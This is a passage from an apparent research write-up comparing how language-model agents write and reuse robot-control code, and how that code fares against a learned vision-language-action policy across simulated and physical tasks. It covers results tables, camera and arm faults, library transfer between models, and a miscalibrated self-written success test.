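The table shows success rates on RoboLab, the hardest of the five groups of simulated tasks. RoboLab has 105 tasks with cluttered tabletops. The long session lasted two hours.

| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | Long session with own library |
|---|---|---|---|
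| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Opus 5's total advantage is 10.9 points, of which 4.8 come from the longer session and 6.1 from the library. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with three short attempts and worst with its own library. Kimi K3 gained a lot from a long session because its first success took a median of 88 minutes. Its 40-minute sessions usually ended too early, and only 10% of them produced a program.

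Across all models and groups of tasks, a library added an average of 12 points when the model succeeded on 30% to 80% of tasks without one. It added 3 points below that range, where models rarely reused what they had saved, and 0.9 points above it, where little remained to improve.

Luck accounts for much of what looks like learning on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where a model had failed completely in two runs without a library. In a new run, the model had some success in 32.5% of these cases with a library and 22.5% without one, so about two thirds of the successes with a library would have happened anyway.

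### Success by distance from practice

Opus 5 also trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), so the study could compare explicit skills written as code with similar skills held implicitly in a network. The agent wrote code for each task, collected the code's attempts as demonstrations and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. This turned programs into a learned policy, the reverse of extracting a program from a network. The VLA did better than the code on 15 of 305 tasks, worse on 126 and equally well on the rest.

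The table shows average success as the test moved away from what the agent had practised.

| Test | Code | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, new starting positions | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks, changed scenes or faulty hardware | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a new simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The rows differ in how the agent practised as well as in distance. In the first two tests, it practised the tasks with feedback from the judge. In the last two, it explored the new scenes without instructions or a judge, invented its own exercises, and was not told the real tasks until it was about to write the final program. With the usual feedback, Opus 5 solved 68.0% of the RoboLab tasks using a library it had begun in the other simulator. Much of the fall to 28.7% therefore comes from practising without reliable feedback.

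The VLA's lead over code on new tasks in the same simulator comes almost entirely from LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of the LIBERO benchmark. On new LIBERO-PRO tasks, the VLA scored 43.6% and code scored 24.9%, but code's results varied widely between runs. On new LIBERO tasks, the VLA scored 42.6% and code scored 41.7%.

The number of demonstrations limited the VLA's performance. It scored 20.8% on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% on those with at least 300. RoboLab's slow simulator produced only about a seventh as many demonstrations per hour as LIBERO's, which may also explain the VLA's poor result on new RoboLab tasks.

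### A moved camera and a faulty arm

Hardware changes affected code and the VLA very differently. Wang and colleagues took policies developed on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested them unchanged on simulated robots, each with one fault. When the camera overlooking the scene had a different position, angle or field of view, code succeeded 9% of the time and the VLA 69%. Under seven other faults, such as a miscalibrated arm, worn gripper pads or a table at the wrong height, code still succeeded 90% of the time.

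The program finds an object in the camera image, measures its distance and converts the result into a position in the room:

$$p_{\text{room}} = R\,p_{\text{camera}} + t$$

$R$ and $t$ are the camera's assumed orientation and position. If the camera has turned by 5 degrees, an object one metre away seems to be about 9 centimetres from where it really is, so the gripper misses it. Measuring again does not help, because every measurement contains the same error. The program does not check whether the camera has moved, and the language model that might have noticed the problem is no longer running.

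The program can correct many other faults without identifying them, because it locates the object again before each move. Suppose the arm covers only 80% of every distance it is told to move. If it starts 10 centimetres away, the first move leaves it 2 centimetres short and the second leaves it 0.4 centimetres short. This works only if the arm measures its own position accurately. The code's success rate was 74% with moderate noise in that measurement and only 4% with severe noise. Across the seven faults, the average success rate fell to about 70% at the most severe setting.

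A VLA turns images directly into movements, so it has no separate value for the camera's position that can become wrong. Moving the camera still makes the images less familiar, so the VLA succeeds somewhat less often. The 69% is also based on only a few results for each kind of camera change. On the same benchmark, moving the camera reduced the average success of eight VLAs from 93% to 45%, and camera changes were also the most harmful kind of change on LIBERO-Plus.

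The weakness is in the finished program, not the agent that wrote it. When Opus 5 could practise on the faulty robots, it solved about 97% of the tasks without being told what was wrong. Once an agent or engineer knows that the camera has moved, fixing the program may only require new values for $R$ and $t$, whereas a VLA would normally need new training data.

### What the library carried over

The functions that agents reused in a new simulator were mostly for gripping objects and controlling the arm, while solutions to particular tasks did not carry over. On LIBERO, for example, Opus 5 encountered a bowl wider than the gripper and wrote a function for pinching its rim, which 66 later programs used. About half of its RoboLab programs used functions it had written on LIBERO.

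Kimi K3 gained even more from its library. One task was to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl. Without the library, its program turned the gripper to match the banana's recorded orientation, the fingers landed on top of the fruit, and all ten attempts failed. With the library, the program used a function from an earlier task to find the banana's long axis and pinch across it, and all ten attempts succeeded.

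Wang and colleagues also followed one general program that Opus 5 improved while exploring RoboLab without instructions. On 12 scenes that the agent had not yet explored, the program's success rate rose from 5.8% to 22.5% as the agent improved its functions in other scenes. By the end, the program succeeded 52% of the time on unexplored tasks that needed only functions already known to work, but 1% of the time on tasks that needed something else, such as taking an object out of a container. Although the experiment followed only one program, this large gap suggests that the agent could combine old skills in new scenes but rarely succeeded when a task needed a skill it lacked.

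A library can also help a model that didn't write it. GPT-5.6 Sol's RoboLab score depended strongly on whose library it received:

| Library | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3's | 55.7% |
| Opus 5's | 60.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether a grip had worked. It kept reusing measurements from earlier tasks even after they had failed in a new scene. The comparison included only one library from each of the other two models, but GPT-5.6 Sol used each library on all 105 tasks in three runs. The model and the time limit stayed the same, so the difference in results comes from what was in the library.

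### A false success detector

Mistakes carry over too. When Opus 5 explored without a judge, it had to write its own test of whether it had put an object in the right place. In one run, it calibrated the test on 16 attempts, and in the three that failed, the object had not moved. So Opus 5 could not tell from these examples whether an object was in the right place or had merely moved, much as an agent could not tell the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun's training levels.

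The test later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent also used the test to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at gripping the object. The agent saved the test's result in its notes as a fact, and every later session received it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

The notes were readable, and a person could have found the mistake by comparing them with video of the attempts, but the process didn't require anyone to do this. Wang and colleagues recommend independently checking any success test that an agent writes for itself and recording where each note came from.

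Similar problems arose on physical robots. Agents practised each task for up to 12 hours, and on four of the five tasks practice ended early if they succeeded ten times in a row. Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten new scenes set up by an operator, and two succeeded in just four. The agents had arranged their own practice scenes and rarely made difficult ones. In a task to push a T-shaped block into position, 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice scenes required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

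In three quarters of the 116 failed or partly successful tests, the program stopped at a limit the agent had set for itself, often after one bad experience. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, decided that the arm could reach only 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 56. Two of the test scenes lay beyond the 49-centimetre limit.

### Competence that stayed in the model

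On the physical robots, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% with finished programs but 88.0% when it controlled the arm live, looking at new images as it went. Its code therefore contained only part of what it could do. Across the models tested, live control took a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt, compared with 3.8 for a program. Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way (70.2% and 66.4%), because it wrote scripts for nearly every movement even when it could act live.

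The figures for physical robots come from one practice run per model and task, with ten test scenes for programs and five for live control. Each run started with an empty library, so these figures provide no evidence that skills carry over from simulation to hardware. The simulated results are more reliable, but three runs per model are too few to rank models with similar scores, and most of the VLA results come from a single run. The agents had equal time but not equal computing power. They also read files describing the simulated objects, which the rules allowed. Opus 5 did this in 88% of its RoboLab runs, but an agent working with real objects would have no such files.

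The explicit skills in these studies also came from implicit ones. A trained language model wrote the code, and a trained network found the objects in the images. A person can read the function Kimi K3 wrote for gripping a banana, but not the knowledge that allowed it to write the function. Wang and colleagues had to withdraw one weaker language model. In one run, it failed to produce a working program for 29 tasks in a row, so it had nothing to save.
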